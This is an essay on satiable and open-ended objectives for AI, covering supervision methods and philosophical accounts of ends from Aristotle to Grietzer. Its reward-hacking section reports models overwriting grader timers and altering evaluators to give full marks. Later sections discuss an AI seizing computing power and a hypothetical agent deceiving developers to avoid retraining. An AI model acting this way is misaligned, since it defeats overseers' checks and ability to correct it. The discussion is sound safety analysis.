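# Satiable and open-ended objectives for AI, and the choice between outcome and process supervision

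## What makes an objective satiable or open-ended?

An agent's objective is what it aims at, or what its designer wants it to aim at. An objective is satiable if the agent can reach a level beyond which more adds nothing. For example, a workshop with an order for ten chairs does nothing more for that order by building an eleventh. An objective is open-ended if getting more, or doing better, always adds something, as it does for a workshop that wants to raise its profit. The difference matters in artificial intelligence (AI) partly because a system with an open-ended objective always has some reason to continue and to seek more resources for doing so. It also matters because developers now give AI systems their aims largely by training them on a numerical score, and a developer can want one kind of objective while training for the other.

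A user with a faulty program and twelve automated tests might ask a coding assistant to "make these tests pass". Once all twelve pass, there is nothing left to do. The same user might instead ask it to "make this program as fast as you can". A better algorithm might cut the running time from 8 seconds to 2, a tighter inner loop to 1.4, and a long struggle with memory layout to 1.38. None of these results completes the task, so the work stops only when the budget, the user's patience or the assistant's ideas run out. People who ask for "as fast as you can" often have a threshold in mind. If the user had asked for "under two seconds", the assistant could have completed the task.

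### Two questions that come apart

An objective is open-ended if more always counts as better, and satiable if at some point it stops counting. Either kind of objective can belong to a task that ends or to one that does not.

| | More stops counting at some level (satiable) | More always counts (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|
| **The pursuit can finish** | Fill one order | Reach the highest score possible by midnight |
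| **The pursuit has no finishing point** | Hold a room at 20 degrees | Raise profit |

The two questions look like one because the familiar cases are filling an order and raising profit. The heating system can do no better while the room is at 20 degrees, so its objective is satiable, but the room will cool again and the job never ends. The player with a midnight deadline has an open-ended objective, since even at 23:59 a player with 9,000 points would rather have 9,100, but the pursuit ends at midnight.

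An objective's wording does not always determine whether it is satiable or open-ended. "The highest score possible" is open-ended in a game with no maximum score, but satiable in bowling, where no one can score more than 300.

Computer scientists who program software agents have studied whether goals can be finished, though under other names. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) reviews the types of goal in use and expresses them in temporal logic, a notation for describing what holds over time. An achievement goal requires a condition to hold *eventually*, and a maintenance goal requires it to hold *always*. An achievement goal can succeed at a definite moment. A maintenance goal can fail at a definite moment but never succeed at one, because the condition could still be broken later. The paper also allows for goals that keep a condition true *until* something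 else happens, so "keep the room at 20 degrees until the guests leave" is a maintenance goal that finishes.

Some objectives require maintaining a state, so reaching it once is not enough. AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 11.1* points out that throwing a chandelier into the air does not achieve the goal of suspending it above the ground. Similarly, a spacecraft's life support must supply oxygen every day. The textbook chapter *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* distinguishes a transient goal, which the agent must achieve at some point along the way, from an achievement goal, which must hold in the final state. The coding example has a milder version of this problem, since an assistant that gets all twelve tests to pass on Tuesday and breaks two of them on Wednesday has met the transient goal but not the achievement goal the user cared about.

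An agent can finish an attainable goal, but ongoing pursuits, such as heating a room or doing mathematics, have no finishing point. Doing mathematics differs from heating a room in that it can be complete in itself at every moment. Even after reaching an attainable goal, an agent that cannot be certain it succeeded may keep checking.

### The same difference in numbers

Utility functions make it easier to see whether more always counts. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Let *n* be the number of chairs the workshop delivers.

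| Utility | n = 5 | n = 9 | n = 10 | n = 11 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if n is at least 10, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(n, 10), the smaller of n and 10 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| minus the distance from 10 | −5 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −990 |
| n | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 1,000 |
| n/(n + 1) | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.917 | 0.999 |

The all-or-nothing function and min(n, 10) are both satiable because neither increases beyond ten chairs, but they differ below ten. If the workshop has wood for only nine chairs, an agent with the all-or-nothing function has no reason to build any, while an agent with min(n, 10) has reason to build all nine. The two agents also treat risk differently. Offered a choice between nine chairs for certain and a coin toss between ten and none, the first takes the toss (an expected utility of 0.5 against 0), and the second takes the nine chairs (9 against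 5).

Scoring minus the distance from ten chairs is also satiable, but an eleventh chair now lowers the score. This kind of function suits room temperature, where 18 and 22 degrees both score −2 against a set point of 20. However, 20.001 degrees scores better than 20.01, so a heating system that can never hold exactly 20 can always improve its score by being more precise. This is why the word "reach" matters in the definition of a satiable objective. Treating everything between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees as equally good removes the problem.

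Of these functions, n/(n + 1) is the easiest to misclassify, because it is bounded but still open-ended. Its value approaches 1 without reaching it, so one more chair always adds to it. The gain is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is about 0.0076 at ten chairs and about a millionth at a thousand. Program speed works the same way if utility is minus the running time in seconds, because the upper bound is zero and no program reaches it.

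For outcomes that are certain, n and n/(n + 1) give the same ranking, and more chairs are always better. When chance is involved, they can rank options differently. A coin toss between a thousand chairs and none is better than ten chairs for sure under n, with an expected utility of 500 against 10, but worse under n/(n + 1), with just under 0.5 against 0.909. *Agent Design Space*, from the same textbook as the chapter on planning goals, calls preferences ordinal when only the order of outcomes matters, and cardinal when the size of the numbers matters too. It also separates goals, which are conditions that hold or fail, from preferences that involve trade-offs. This distinction is similar to the one between satiable and open-ended objectives but not the same, since min(n, 10) gives credit by degrees and is still satiable.

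An open-ended objective with diminishing gains can become satiable when the agent also counts the effort it spends. Suppose the effort of making each chair subtracts 0.01 from the workshop's utility. Under n/(n + 1), the best number of chairs is then nine, because the tenth would add slightly less than 0.01. Under plain n, the workshop would keep building forever, since each chair adds 1. Effort is probably most of the reason why programmers who set out to make something as fast as they can eventually stop. An agent whose utility wasn't reduced by spending time and effort would lack that reason.

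### "Open-endedness" as a research field uses the term

Machine-learning researchers also use "open-endedness" in a different sense. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines it as a property of a system relative to an observer. A system that produces a sequence of artefacts, such as aircraft designs, proofs or strategies, is open-ended if the artefacts are both novel and learnable. They are novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, some later artefact will always be harder to predict than the ones before it. They are learnable if seeing more of the history makes a given artefact easier to predict.

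A television showing random static lacks novelty, because a viewer soon learns the statistics of the static and then sees nothing new. If the television instead keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails on learnability, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next. Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only for a time. For AdA, an agent that learns an ever wider range of tasks in a simulated world, novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

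This is a claim about what a system produces, whereas an open-ended objective concerns what counts as better. Either can occur without the other. A factory run to make as many identical paper clips as possible has an open-ended objective but produces nothing novel. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is one of the main examples of open-endedness in Hughes and colleagues, because its successive versions kept surprising human experts who could still learn from them. Yet each game of Go ends, and if a win counts the same whatever the margin, the objective in each game is satiable.

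### How training expresses an objective

Few developers write a utility function directly into a system. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A *policy* gives the probability that the system takes each action in each situation. A *reward* is the number the system receives after an action. An *episode* is a single run that ends, such as a game or an attempt at a coding task. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, sometimes discounted so that later rewards count for less.

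A designer could reward a robot for getting out of a maze in two ways that correspond to the user's two requests. In both, the episode ends at the exit. If the reward is 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, the return is 1 whether the escape takes 20 steps or 2,000, so the robot gains nothing by escaping faster. If the reward is −1 for every step before the exit, the return is −20 or −2,000, and each step saved raises it until the robot has found the shortest route.

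The discount keeps the return finite when an activity has no natural end. If the reward is 1 at every step and each later reward counts for 0.9 of the one before, the total approaches 10 but never reaches it. The total is about 6.5 after ten steps and 9.95 after fifty. Like n/(n + 1), the discounted return has an upper limit, but every further step still adds to it.

Developers must also decide what to score. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines *outcome supervision* as feedback that comes only after the final output, and *process supervision* as feedback on the quality of each intermediate step. In the paper's formal version, the learner receives the same sequence of situations and actions either way, but it also receives a reward for each step under process supervision and only the total reward under outcome supervision. A *process reward model* is a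 separate model that developers train to score the steps, so that people don't have to score every step by hand.

The choice between process and outcome supervision is a matter of degree. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines an intermediate arrangement where the learner gets a verdict on every *k*-th step. This is close to process supervision when *k* is 1 and becomes outcome supervision when *k* is as large as the whole task. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) notes that developers can use either kind of feedback to train a model that writes out its reasoning, so the written reasoning doesn't show that the training was process-based. A grader who checks only the final answer will also reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning, which *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) identifies as the main weakness of this method.

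The choice between outcome and process supervision does not determine whether an objective is satiable. An outcome grader can record pass or fail, or it can record the running time in milliseconds. A process grader can check five items on a list, or it can award a point for every sound step, with no limit on the number of steps.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as meeting the letter of a task without solving it as desired. One example in the paper is a household robot whose designer wants a clean house and rewards it for minimising visible clutter. The robot can score well by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

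An assistant can game both of the user's requests. It can make tests pass by altering them, and make a program look fast by interfering with the clock. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports both kinds of behaviour in models tested on programming and AI research tasks. When models were asked to speed up a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of numerical code), METR found hacks in 6 of 24 runs, such as overwriting the grader's timer. When they were asked to speed up a larger script, it found hacks in all 21 runs, such as computing the answer beforehand and storing it.

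The same set of results shows that models also hack tasks where a perfect score is possible. On a task that involved solving programming-contest problems, they did so in 12 of 28 runs, in some cases by altering the evaluator so that it always returned full marks. The runs are few, the models date from mid-2025, and the tasks differ in much besides their scoring, so the figures cannot show which kind of objective leads to more hacking.

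### What the reward measures and what the system pursues

The reward used to grade behaviour in training is different from the states of the world that the trained system then steers towards. A *success metric* is the quantity that determines how well a state scores, and a *target state* is a state that the agent's actions aim to bring about. For someone who crosses the street for an ice cream, the target state is having the ice cream. The brain's reward signal taught that person to like ice cream, but most people are not thinking about that signal as they cross.

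Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues for distinguishing the reward used to train an AI from the objective the AI learns. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, which were mostly about rubbish and bins. Turner therefore expects a robot that cares about rubbish rather than one that schemes to get at the button. Training does select for high reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. For example, if the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

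Part of Turner's argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to favour many of the same means, such as acquiring resources or protecting their current goals from change. According to Turner, a robot that wants rubbish put away and understands what the button does would not press it, because pressing it would make the robot stop putting rubbish away.

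It is less clear how far this argument applies to current systems. Turner limits it to one family of training methods and says he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and about AI systems that pursue them, so rewards can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present. There is also a case for giving reward a larger role than Turner does. An agent that keeps learning while it acts has to weigh a known good against the value of trying something new, which seems to require a common measure. In a talk on what reward corresponds to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes a tension between two demands on reward, that it be simple enough to serve as a training signal and that it be what the agent is ultimately trying to get.

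The distinction between metric and target still holds despite these doubts, and it matters for satiable objectives. Suppose developers train a delivery robot with a reward of 1 once it has delivered at least ten parcels, and every training episode contains exactly ten. A policy of stopping after ten parcels and a policy of delivering every available parcel would behave identically in training and earn the same return. In a warehouse with 500 parcels, the first would deliver ten and the second would deliver all 500. Adding spare parcels to the training episodes would not fix this on its own, because the reward stays the same above ten. To discourage extra deliveries, the developers would have to penalize them, either with a small penalty for each trip or with a reward that falls as the count moves away from ten.

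The mismatch can also go the other way. A robot that earns a point for every empty can it collects has an open-ended reward. If it trains only in small offices with four or five cans on the floor, it may learn to clear the room and then stop.

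## Must a chain of means end in a goal that can be reached?

People want many things only as means to other things. A joiner buys a chisel to make chairs, makes chairs to earn money, and earns money to pay the rent. An *instrumental regress* is a chain like this with no last member, so the joiner would want each thing for the sake of another and nothing for itself. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, gave the classic argument that not all desire can work this way. If he was right, anyone who acts for reasons wants at least one thing for itself. It does not follow that this thing is a goal the person could reach and be done with.

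His argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever people choose, they choose either for its own sake or for the sake of something else.
2. If they chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain of reasons would go on for ever.
3. If the chain went on for ever, their desire would be "empty and vain".
4. Their desire is not empty and vain.
5. So they choose at least one thing for its own sake.

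Aristotle puts the middle of this argument in a parenthesis and takes the fourth premise for granted. He does not explain why an endless chain would leave desire empty, but some arithmetic makes the idea plausible. Suppose each thing in the chain is worth exactly as much as the next thing it leads to. They could then all be worth 10, or 1,000, or nothing, and the chain itself does not determine which. Now suppose each thing is worth only 0.9 times as much as the next, because the next is a step further away. If the first thing is worth 1, the hundredth must be worth about 34,000, and later ones even more. If there is any limit to what a thing can be worth, the values are consistent only if everything in the chain is worth nothing.

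A chain of means can also go on for ever by looping, as when the joiner eats in order to work and works in order to eat. The philosopher Kieran Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, notes that tracing all value back to something valuable in itself assumes that explanations of value cannot be circular. That assumption looks safe for a circle of pure means, since a joiner who eats only to work and works only to eat has no more reason to do either than someone whose means lead endlessly to further means. It is harder to judge for circles whose members also have some value of their own, and a recent proposal about AI depends on such circles.

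### Many chains, many ends

The argument shows at most that every chain ends somewhere, not that all chains end in the same place. Similarly, if every child in a school has a mother, it does not follow that they all have the same mother. The joiner may earn money to be at home with her children and practise scales to play the violin well, without wanting either end for the sake of the other.

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), accused Aristotle of moving illegitimately from the claim that every chain of means must end somewhere to the claim that all chains must end in the same place. The text allows a more charitable reading. Aristotle writes that *if* we desire everything else for the sake of one end, that end must be the chief good, and a few chapters later he allows that there may be more than one. He then argues separately for ranking happiness highest, on the grounds that people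 choose honour, pleasure and reason both for their own sake and for the sake of happiness, whereas no one chooses happiness for the sake of honour. Someone could reject that ranking and still accept the argument that every chain must end somewhere.

The gap matters for artificial agents because even if one of an agent's chains of means ends in an attainable goal, its other chains may end elsewhere. A delivery robot might charge its battery to deliver ten parcels, but also have learned to keep its map of the warehouse up to date as an end in itself. After delivering the tenth parcel, it would still aim to keep the map up to date.

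A goal wanted for its own sake may also be impossible to reach. A workshop owner might want as many chairs as possible and have no further use for them. He wants wood to make chairs and chairs for their own sake, so there is no regress. Nothing in Aristotle's argument makes this desire empty, even though the owner will never have all the chairs he wants. The argument rules out an agent that wants nothing for its own sake, but it doesn't rule out open-ended objectives.

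### Ends that are activities

Aristotle thought that a chain of means could end in an activity rather than a finished product. He opens the *Ethics* by saying that some ends are products, as a ship is the end of shipbuilding, and others are the activities themselves. He concludes that happiness, the chief good, is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue over a complete life, so no one finishes it at a particular time.

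Aristotle also holds that happiness is self-sufficient, meaning that on its own it makes life lack nothing. He reasons that if happiness were one good among others, adding even the smallest good would improve on it. So a person living happily has no reason to accumulate more happiness, and no point at which to stop living well. In the previous section's four-cell table, his chief good would belong in the same cell as the heated room, as a satiable objective with no finishing point.

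In a difficult passage of the *Metaphysics* (book Theta, chapter 6), Aristotle draws the contrast more sharply, separating a process (*kinesis*), such as learning or building, from a complete activity (*energeia*), such as seeing, thinking or living well. The test is whether people have already done the thing while they are still doing it. Someone who is learning a poem has not yet learned it, but someone who is looking at the sea has already seen it. Scholars disagree about the passage. Setiya adopts this reading with some caution and mentions a rival one, on which complete activities are static conditions rather than things people do. Aristotle also lists walking as a process, which fits the test only if he means walking from one place to another.

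Twentieth-century philosophers turned the contrast into a classification of verbs. In a 1957 paper, Zeno Vendler distinguished activities, such as pushing a cart, from accomplishments, such as drawing a circle, which take time and have a set endpoint. He separately classified achievements, such as reaching a summit, which happen at a moment, and states, such as knowing something. Anthony Kenny, in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), restated Aristotle's test in terms of what sentences imply. "She is building a house" implies that she has not yet built it, so he called building a house a performance. "She is laughing" implies that she has laughed, so laughing is an activity. The test also works on jobs people give to software. An assistant that is making twelve tests pass has not yet made them pass, while an assistant that is watching a server for faults has already watched it.

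Setiya's version uses the terms *telic* and *atelic*, from linguistics. A telic activity, such as walking home or writing an essay, has a built-in endpoint at which it is complete. An atelic activity, such as going for a walk or spending time with friends, has no such endpoint. People can stop doing it, and eventually will, but they cannot complete it. This is close to the difference between an attainable goal and an ongoing pursuit, except that Setiya also counts projects with unreachable endpoints, such as listing all the prime numbers, as telic. A machine given that task would have a definite endpoint but would never reach it.

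Raising profit shows that "atelic" covers two different things. A firm that is raising its profit has already raised it a little, so by Kenny's test this is an activity like laughing, and no level of profit completes it. But Setiya describes atelic activities as more than inexhaustible, because anyone doing one already has what they want from it, as fully as possible. That is true of a walk with a friend but not of raising profit, since the firm would always prefer to be further along. An AI system whose ongoing pursuit resembles raising profit always has a reason to gather more, whereas one whose pursuit resembles the walk has no reason to gather more of anything. Neither pursuit has a finishing point, so the lack of one cannot by itself make an objective dangerous.

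### What success does to a project

Setiya draws his distinction to explain a kind of midlife crisis in which a person's projects go well and still feel empty. His model is John Stuart Mill, who at 20 concluded that he would not be happy even if every reform he hoped for came about at once. Setiya also imagines a scientist who solves one problem after another and believes that each solution matters in itself, but wonders what her work amounts to. Her problem is not an instrumental regress, because each of her projects is worth something on its own.

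He thinks the trouble is that succeeding at a telic project ends it. The scientist's problem gives direction to her days only while it remains unsolved, yet all her effort goes into solving it. He compares this to making friends for the sake of saying goodbye. Living for ever would not help, since it would only lengthen the list of projects. He thinks it would help to care more about atelic activities and to reverse the order of reasons, for example by writing an essay in order to study Aristotle instead of studying Aristotle in order to write an essay.

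One objection is that a finished project can go on mattering because people look back on it with pleasure. Setiya agrees, but replies that looking back is itself atelic. He makes a larger concession when he grants that people can only do philosophy by reading a particular book or writing a particular paper, so even someone who has taken his advice keeps using projects up. He also denies that finished work has value only as a means, but says with "much self-doubt" that in the ideal life we could treat it as only a means without being mistaken.

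Setiya regards it as a defect in a human life that finishing a project ends its hold on the person, but most users want this from a tool. Someone who asks an assistant to make twelve tests pass wants it to stop working on that project once they pass. Setiya's remedy may be good advice for a person, but it would be unwelcome in an assistant. An assistant that repaired tests *in order to be at work on code* would be treating an attainable goal as an occasion for a pursuit with no end, so it would have a reason to find more tests to repair or to leave some work for tomorrow.

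### Hobbes on desire without a last object

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes denied that there is any final end or greatest good of the kind the old moral philosophers wrote about. He described happiness as "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another", in which getting one thing is only the way to the next. He thought a person whose desires had ended could no more go on living than one whose senses had stopped.

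Aristotle is asking about a person's reasons at a single time, while Hobbes is mostly describing what happens over a lifetime, so Hobbes need not be accepting the regress that Aristotle thought impossible, even though he appears to. A man can want his dinner for its own sake tonight and something else for its own sake tomorrow. Each of those chains is short and ends in something he wants for itself, although the series of desires continues until he dies. If Hobbes meant that people want *every* object only as a path to the next, Aristotle's argument would apply to him in full. The first reading fits the rest of what Hobbes says, because he adds that people want to secure the way to their future desires as well as to enjoy something once.

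That concern for the future leads to Hobbes's best-known claim about motives, that people have a restless desire for power after power which ceases only in death. Greed is not the only cause, he says, because even a person content with a moderate amount may be unable to make sure of keeping it without acquiring more. Insecurity gives such a person an unlimited desire for means, even though their desire for enjoyment is limited. A reachable goal does not remove that insecurity if the agent also has to worry about losing what it has reached.

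### Practices that sustain themselves

A chain of means may end in a finished product, in an activity, or in a quantity that can always grow. In *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, Peli Grietzer rejects the idea of a chain altogether. He argues that rational people do not have goals and that rational AI systems should not have them either. In his view, people fit their actions to *practices*, such as mathematics, friendship or athletics. He takes the word from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre and uses it to mean a network in which actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources develop and sustain one another.

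Grietzer calls a practice *eudaimonic*, after Aristotle's word for happiness or flourishing, if actions that score highly by its standards reliably tend to bring about more such actions later. An agent reasons eudaimonically if it tries to raise the total of these scores, but only through high-scoring actions. Grietzer's slogan for this is "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone who cares about honesty in this way tries to make the future more honest and uses only honest means.

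His main example comes from an article by the mathematician Terence Tao on what makes mathematics good. Tao lists many qualities, such as elegance, rigour and strong theorems, and finds none of them decisive. The best work also belongs to a larger mathematical story, building on earlier achievements and leading to later ones. Tao observes that work good in one of these ways tends to lead to work good in the others, and he takes this as a tentative sign that a single thing, good mathematics, lies behind them all.

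Grietzer generalises the point into what he calls the *material efficacy condition*. Under this condition, the phrase "mathematical excellence" refers to something only if the most excellent mathematical actions are also roughly the best at bringing about further excellence. He compares this with health. A healthy tiger tends to still be healthy five minutes later, because its body maintains itself and it behaves in ways that keep it alive. This tendency does not define a healthy tiger, since healthy humans have it too, but nothing could count as healthy without it.

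Proofs matter partly because they advance the field, and the field matters partly because it yields proofs. Aristotle's argument leaves out circular cases like this. Grietzer thinks that philosophers who reason in terms of goals draw the wrong lesson from them. When these philosophers find that something valuable is also useful, they suspect that it was only ever valuable for its usefulness. Grietzer takes the usefulness as evidence that the value is real. He says that people defend quantum physics by pointing to the technologies that came out of it, without meaning that those technologies are its only value.

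A simple calculation shows how a circle of means can have value. Suppose proofs are worth 1 on their own plus half the worth of the field, and the field is worth 1 on its own plus half the worth of proofs. Each is then worth 2. If neither had any worth of its own, each would be worth 0, as with the joiner who works to eat and eats to work. Mutual support can therefore increase value but cannot create it from nothing. Grietzer would object to this calculation because he denies that what mathematicians value can be cleanly separated from their beliefs about what leads to what. But if the two can't be separated, it is harder to say what his argument adds to the observation that some activities sustain themselves.

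His account depends heavily on the restriction on means. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who argued that a community of scientists trying to maximise truth would predictably resort to fraud. Science corrects itself because scientists mostly try to influence its course by submitting good work, which others can test, rather than by bribery or threats. If each scientist used any effective means to steer the field towards what they believed to be true, no one's mistakes would be tested this way. Grietzer admits that this argument might not deter an agent already powerful enough to simulate whole civilisations and pick the best course directly.

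### An agent devoted to mathematics

Grietzer's hard case is an AI mathematician that is fully able to act in the world. More computing power would let it do more mathematics, and the quickest way to get that power might be to take it from everybody else. The agent's objective is open-ended in the sense used here, because it tries to raise a total that has no obvious ceiling. The only safeguard is the restriction to high-scoring *mathematical* actions, which should rule out stealing computing power because theft is not a mathematical action.

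Mathematicians do many things besides proving theorems. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. He asks the same about an AI that opens a programming console, searches the web for new papers or harvests the Earth for computing power. He thinks these questions are complicated but not senseless.

Willem Fourie's *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025) uses another of Aristotle's ideas, *hypothetical necessity*, to explain the pressure towards acquiring resources. Under this idea, some things are necessary for a given end, as bricks and beams are for a house. Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts, with ends that designers, trainers and users impose from outside. If trainers reward long-range planning and then put the system somewhere with scarce resources, the end may require acquiring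 resources, even though no one asked for it. Other troublesome behaviour happens by accident, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and meets someone who owes him money. Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals, for instance by shortening the system's planning horizon, and should not expect to remove them as they would a bug.

His account suits attainable goals better than open-ended ones. A house requires a certain number of bricks, and a builder who has them needs no more. The AI mathematician doesn't require the planet's computing power to prove any particular theorem, but it could always use more, and that is the more worrying relation between means and end. Hypothetical necessity explains why an agent would gather what a task needs, but not why it would keep gathering afterwards, which the open-endedness of the objective has to explain.

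Grietzer answers the hard case in two parts, first suggesting that practices have natural boundaries. A person's mathematical life may hold together somewhat as an organism does, so that we can distinguish growth from within, such as learning a new technique, from outside intervention, such as someone supplying an office. On this view, taking over a planet lies outside mathematics even if it would benefit mathematics. He allows that there may be several good places to draw the line.

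Someone still has to build the offices, so Grietzer adds *support practices*, which look after the needs of another practice and have their own standards. For example, a good couples' therapist serves a relationship without being part of it, and respecting that difference is part of being good at therapy. He thinks the boundary of a practice will be most stable when a support practice handles its money, maintenance and equipment. Acquiring computers would then be a job for someone or something other than the AI mathematician, working to that job's own standards.

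But he recognizes that this shifts the problem rather than solving it. He imagines an AI therapist on Mars that treats one couple with perfect tact and harvests the Earth for computing power so that it can treat them even better. The standards of couples' therapy don't protect the people on Earth. He thinks they are protected by virtues that apply to everything an agent does, such as kindness, honesty and respect. So the AI mathematician leaves the Earth alone more because it is kind than because it is a good mathematician. He treats these virtues as practices too, but ones that aren't limited to a particular domain.

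Grietzer proposes a decision rule for the virtues. The agent gives each possible action one score for how much the action shows the virtue, and another for how much of the virtue the agent can expect in its own later actions. It then adds the two scores. Both have a maximum, and the maximum for future actions is much lower. The invented numbers below illustrate the rule for honesty, with a maximum of 10 for the action and 3 for the future.

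| Possible action | Honesty of the action | Expected future honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a full and truthful answer | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Give a shorter truthful answer and correct a misleading record | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Deceive the developers to stop them retraining it to be less honest | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The agent gives up a little honesty now for much more later, but future gains can add at most 3 points, so it never chooses an action that scores more than 3 points below an alternative. An agent that maximised lifetime honesty would have no such limit and might well choose the deception. Grietzer regards this limit as the rule's main advantage for AI safety, since developers want to be able to correct a system without it resisting to protect its good qualities.

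The rule depends on the quality of the scores. If the agent rated harvesting the Earth as an unusually generous act towards future mathematicians, the rule would not prevent it. Grietzer also says that acting excellently is the best way to promote excellence in ordinary circumstances, and he gives an example of an exception. In it, a billionaire promises 100 billion dollars to mathematics if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. People rarely get such offers, but a very capable agent might get them often, or arrange them, because the more it can do, the more ways it will find to help mathematics without doing good mathematics.

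### Does the formula fit too much?

One reader of Grietzer's essay replied that if the nature of a machine is to optimise, then "promote x x-ingly" becomes "optimise optimisation optimally", which sets no limit on anything. The reader added that if machines have some other kind of excellence, Grietzer needs to say what it is and why it would agree with human virtue. The reader also complained that Grietzer imposes human standards on machines from outside, much as the fraudulent scientists in his example impose their own theory of the truth on science.

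The complaint about imposition seems weak, because an AI system has no practice of its own before anyone trains it, and on Fourie's account an artefact only ever has ends that people gave it. The point about optimising is more serious, and it does not depend on the nature of machines. Money-making also fits the definition of a eudaimonic practice, since a profitable investment, judged by the standards of investing, reliably provides the capital for further profitable investments. "Raise profit profitably" satisfies the formula at least as well as "promote mathematics mathematically". Seizing power is similar, since it makes it easier to seize more.

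Grietzer says that his conditions are not sufficient, but he has a partial reply. The material efficacy condition requires excellence to go together with many smaller things that already seem valuable, as good mathematics goes together with clear exposition and elegant proofs. That may exclude the bare pursuit of power, but the exclusion would then depend on the judgement about which smaller things are valuable, not on the self-sustaining structure. An agent's designers would have to get that judgement right, as they would for an agent with a goal.

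Another doubt is what makes an agent of this kind act at all. An agent with a goal can predict the results of its options and pick the one that serves the goal best. Kindness, by contrast, looks more like a description of how someone behaves than a procedure for deciding what to do. Grietzer's decision rule partly answers this doubt because an agent could compute it, but the rule brings back scores, expectations and a sum to maximise. He concedes in a note that one can describe his agents as maximising expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking utility function that depends on how they act as well as on the results.

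### Training for a practice

In an appendix, Grietzer asks whether reinforcement learning could produce such an agent. Trainers would use a reward model, probably a language model, to reward actions for showing some quality x. They would then pass the total reward through a function that levels off towards a limit. The result, like n/(n + 1), is bounded but still open-ended. The limit reduces what the agent could gain by accumulating a vast amount of excellence, but the agent still has some reason to continue.

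Grietzer sets four conditions for this to work. First, rewarding the quality in some situations must teach the system to show it in new ones. Second, developing the quality by practising it must work about as well as gaining power first and then using that power to pursue the quality. Otherwise, training will favour the general pursuit of power. For example, someone who wants to act in great theatre could start in a regional company and let each good performance lead to a better part, or could first become President of the United States and then have directors queue up to cast them. Third, for every ability that developers need the system to have, it must be able to improve in that ability and in the quality together. Grietzer says the most effective engineering managers may be ruthless, but a nice one can still get better at the job without becoming less nice. Fourth, the trained system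 must provide the basis for a better reward model, which human experts judge to be closer to what they meant, and developers must be able to repeat the process.

Grietzer reports no training run, so these remain conditions to test. The condition that a practice must sustain itself matters most to the question of endless accumulation, and whether it holds depends heavily on the environment. In his example, the regional actor succeeds because theatres reward good acting and becoming President is very hard. A training environment where computing power was easy to seize would reward seizing it instead. Rewarding each excellent act also risks teaching the system to seek occasions for such acts whether or not anyone needs them.

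He has another reason for expecting practices to last. An agent that pursues a goal by any means will strengthen parts of itself that serve the goal for a while but may later displace it. He gives the example of a democratic government that sets up a secret police to root out enemies of democracy and pays it more whenever it reports finding some. If every part of an agent must act democratically, or honestly, success strengthens that quality throughout the agent. This is plausible if observers can score the quality accurately, but if they can't, success strengthens whatever looks honest to them.

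### Virtues as objectives

Richard Ngo's *Aligning to Virtues* (2026) reaches a similar proposal with less philosophical argument. Ngo, who works on AI safety, compares four things developers might instil in an AI. If they give it values about how the world should turn out, it has an incentive to acquire power to pursue them. That brings it into conflict with people who hold other values and with people who share its values but do not trust it. Rules such as never harming humans are safer but rigid, and people will fight over who writes them. An obedient AI will do terrible things if a user asks. Ngo would prefer virtues such as integrity, kindness and dutifulness, which he would also want in a politician. He points out that a person who follows a rule against lying may still mislead others, while an honest person makes an effort to ensure that others understand.

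Ngo, like Grietzer, values virtues partly because they spread. Honest agents can trust one another, and that trust gives each more reason to stay honest. In reply to a reader, Ngo says that someone who loves another person will want things to go well for that person and will plan accordingly. Virtuous agents would therefore still have goals and chains of means. Each chain would start from a situation that called for kindness and end when the person was all right, and the agent would not be trying to increase a total amount of kindness.

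Readers of *Aligning to Virtues* questioned whether naming virtues is enough to specify how an AI should behave. One asked to whom the AI would be kind and to what it would owe its duty, since people have felt dutiful towards very bad causes. Another said that cultures used to select virtues through long competition and sometimes conquest, and asked who would select them now. Ngo suggested a mixture of methods, including letting different people develop different virtues in their own AIs. The mixture also included reasoning about the consequences of each virtue, which brings back some of the thinking he hoped to avoid.

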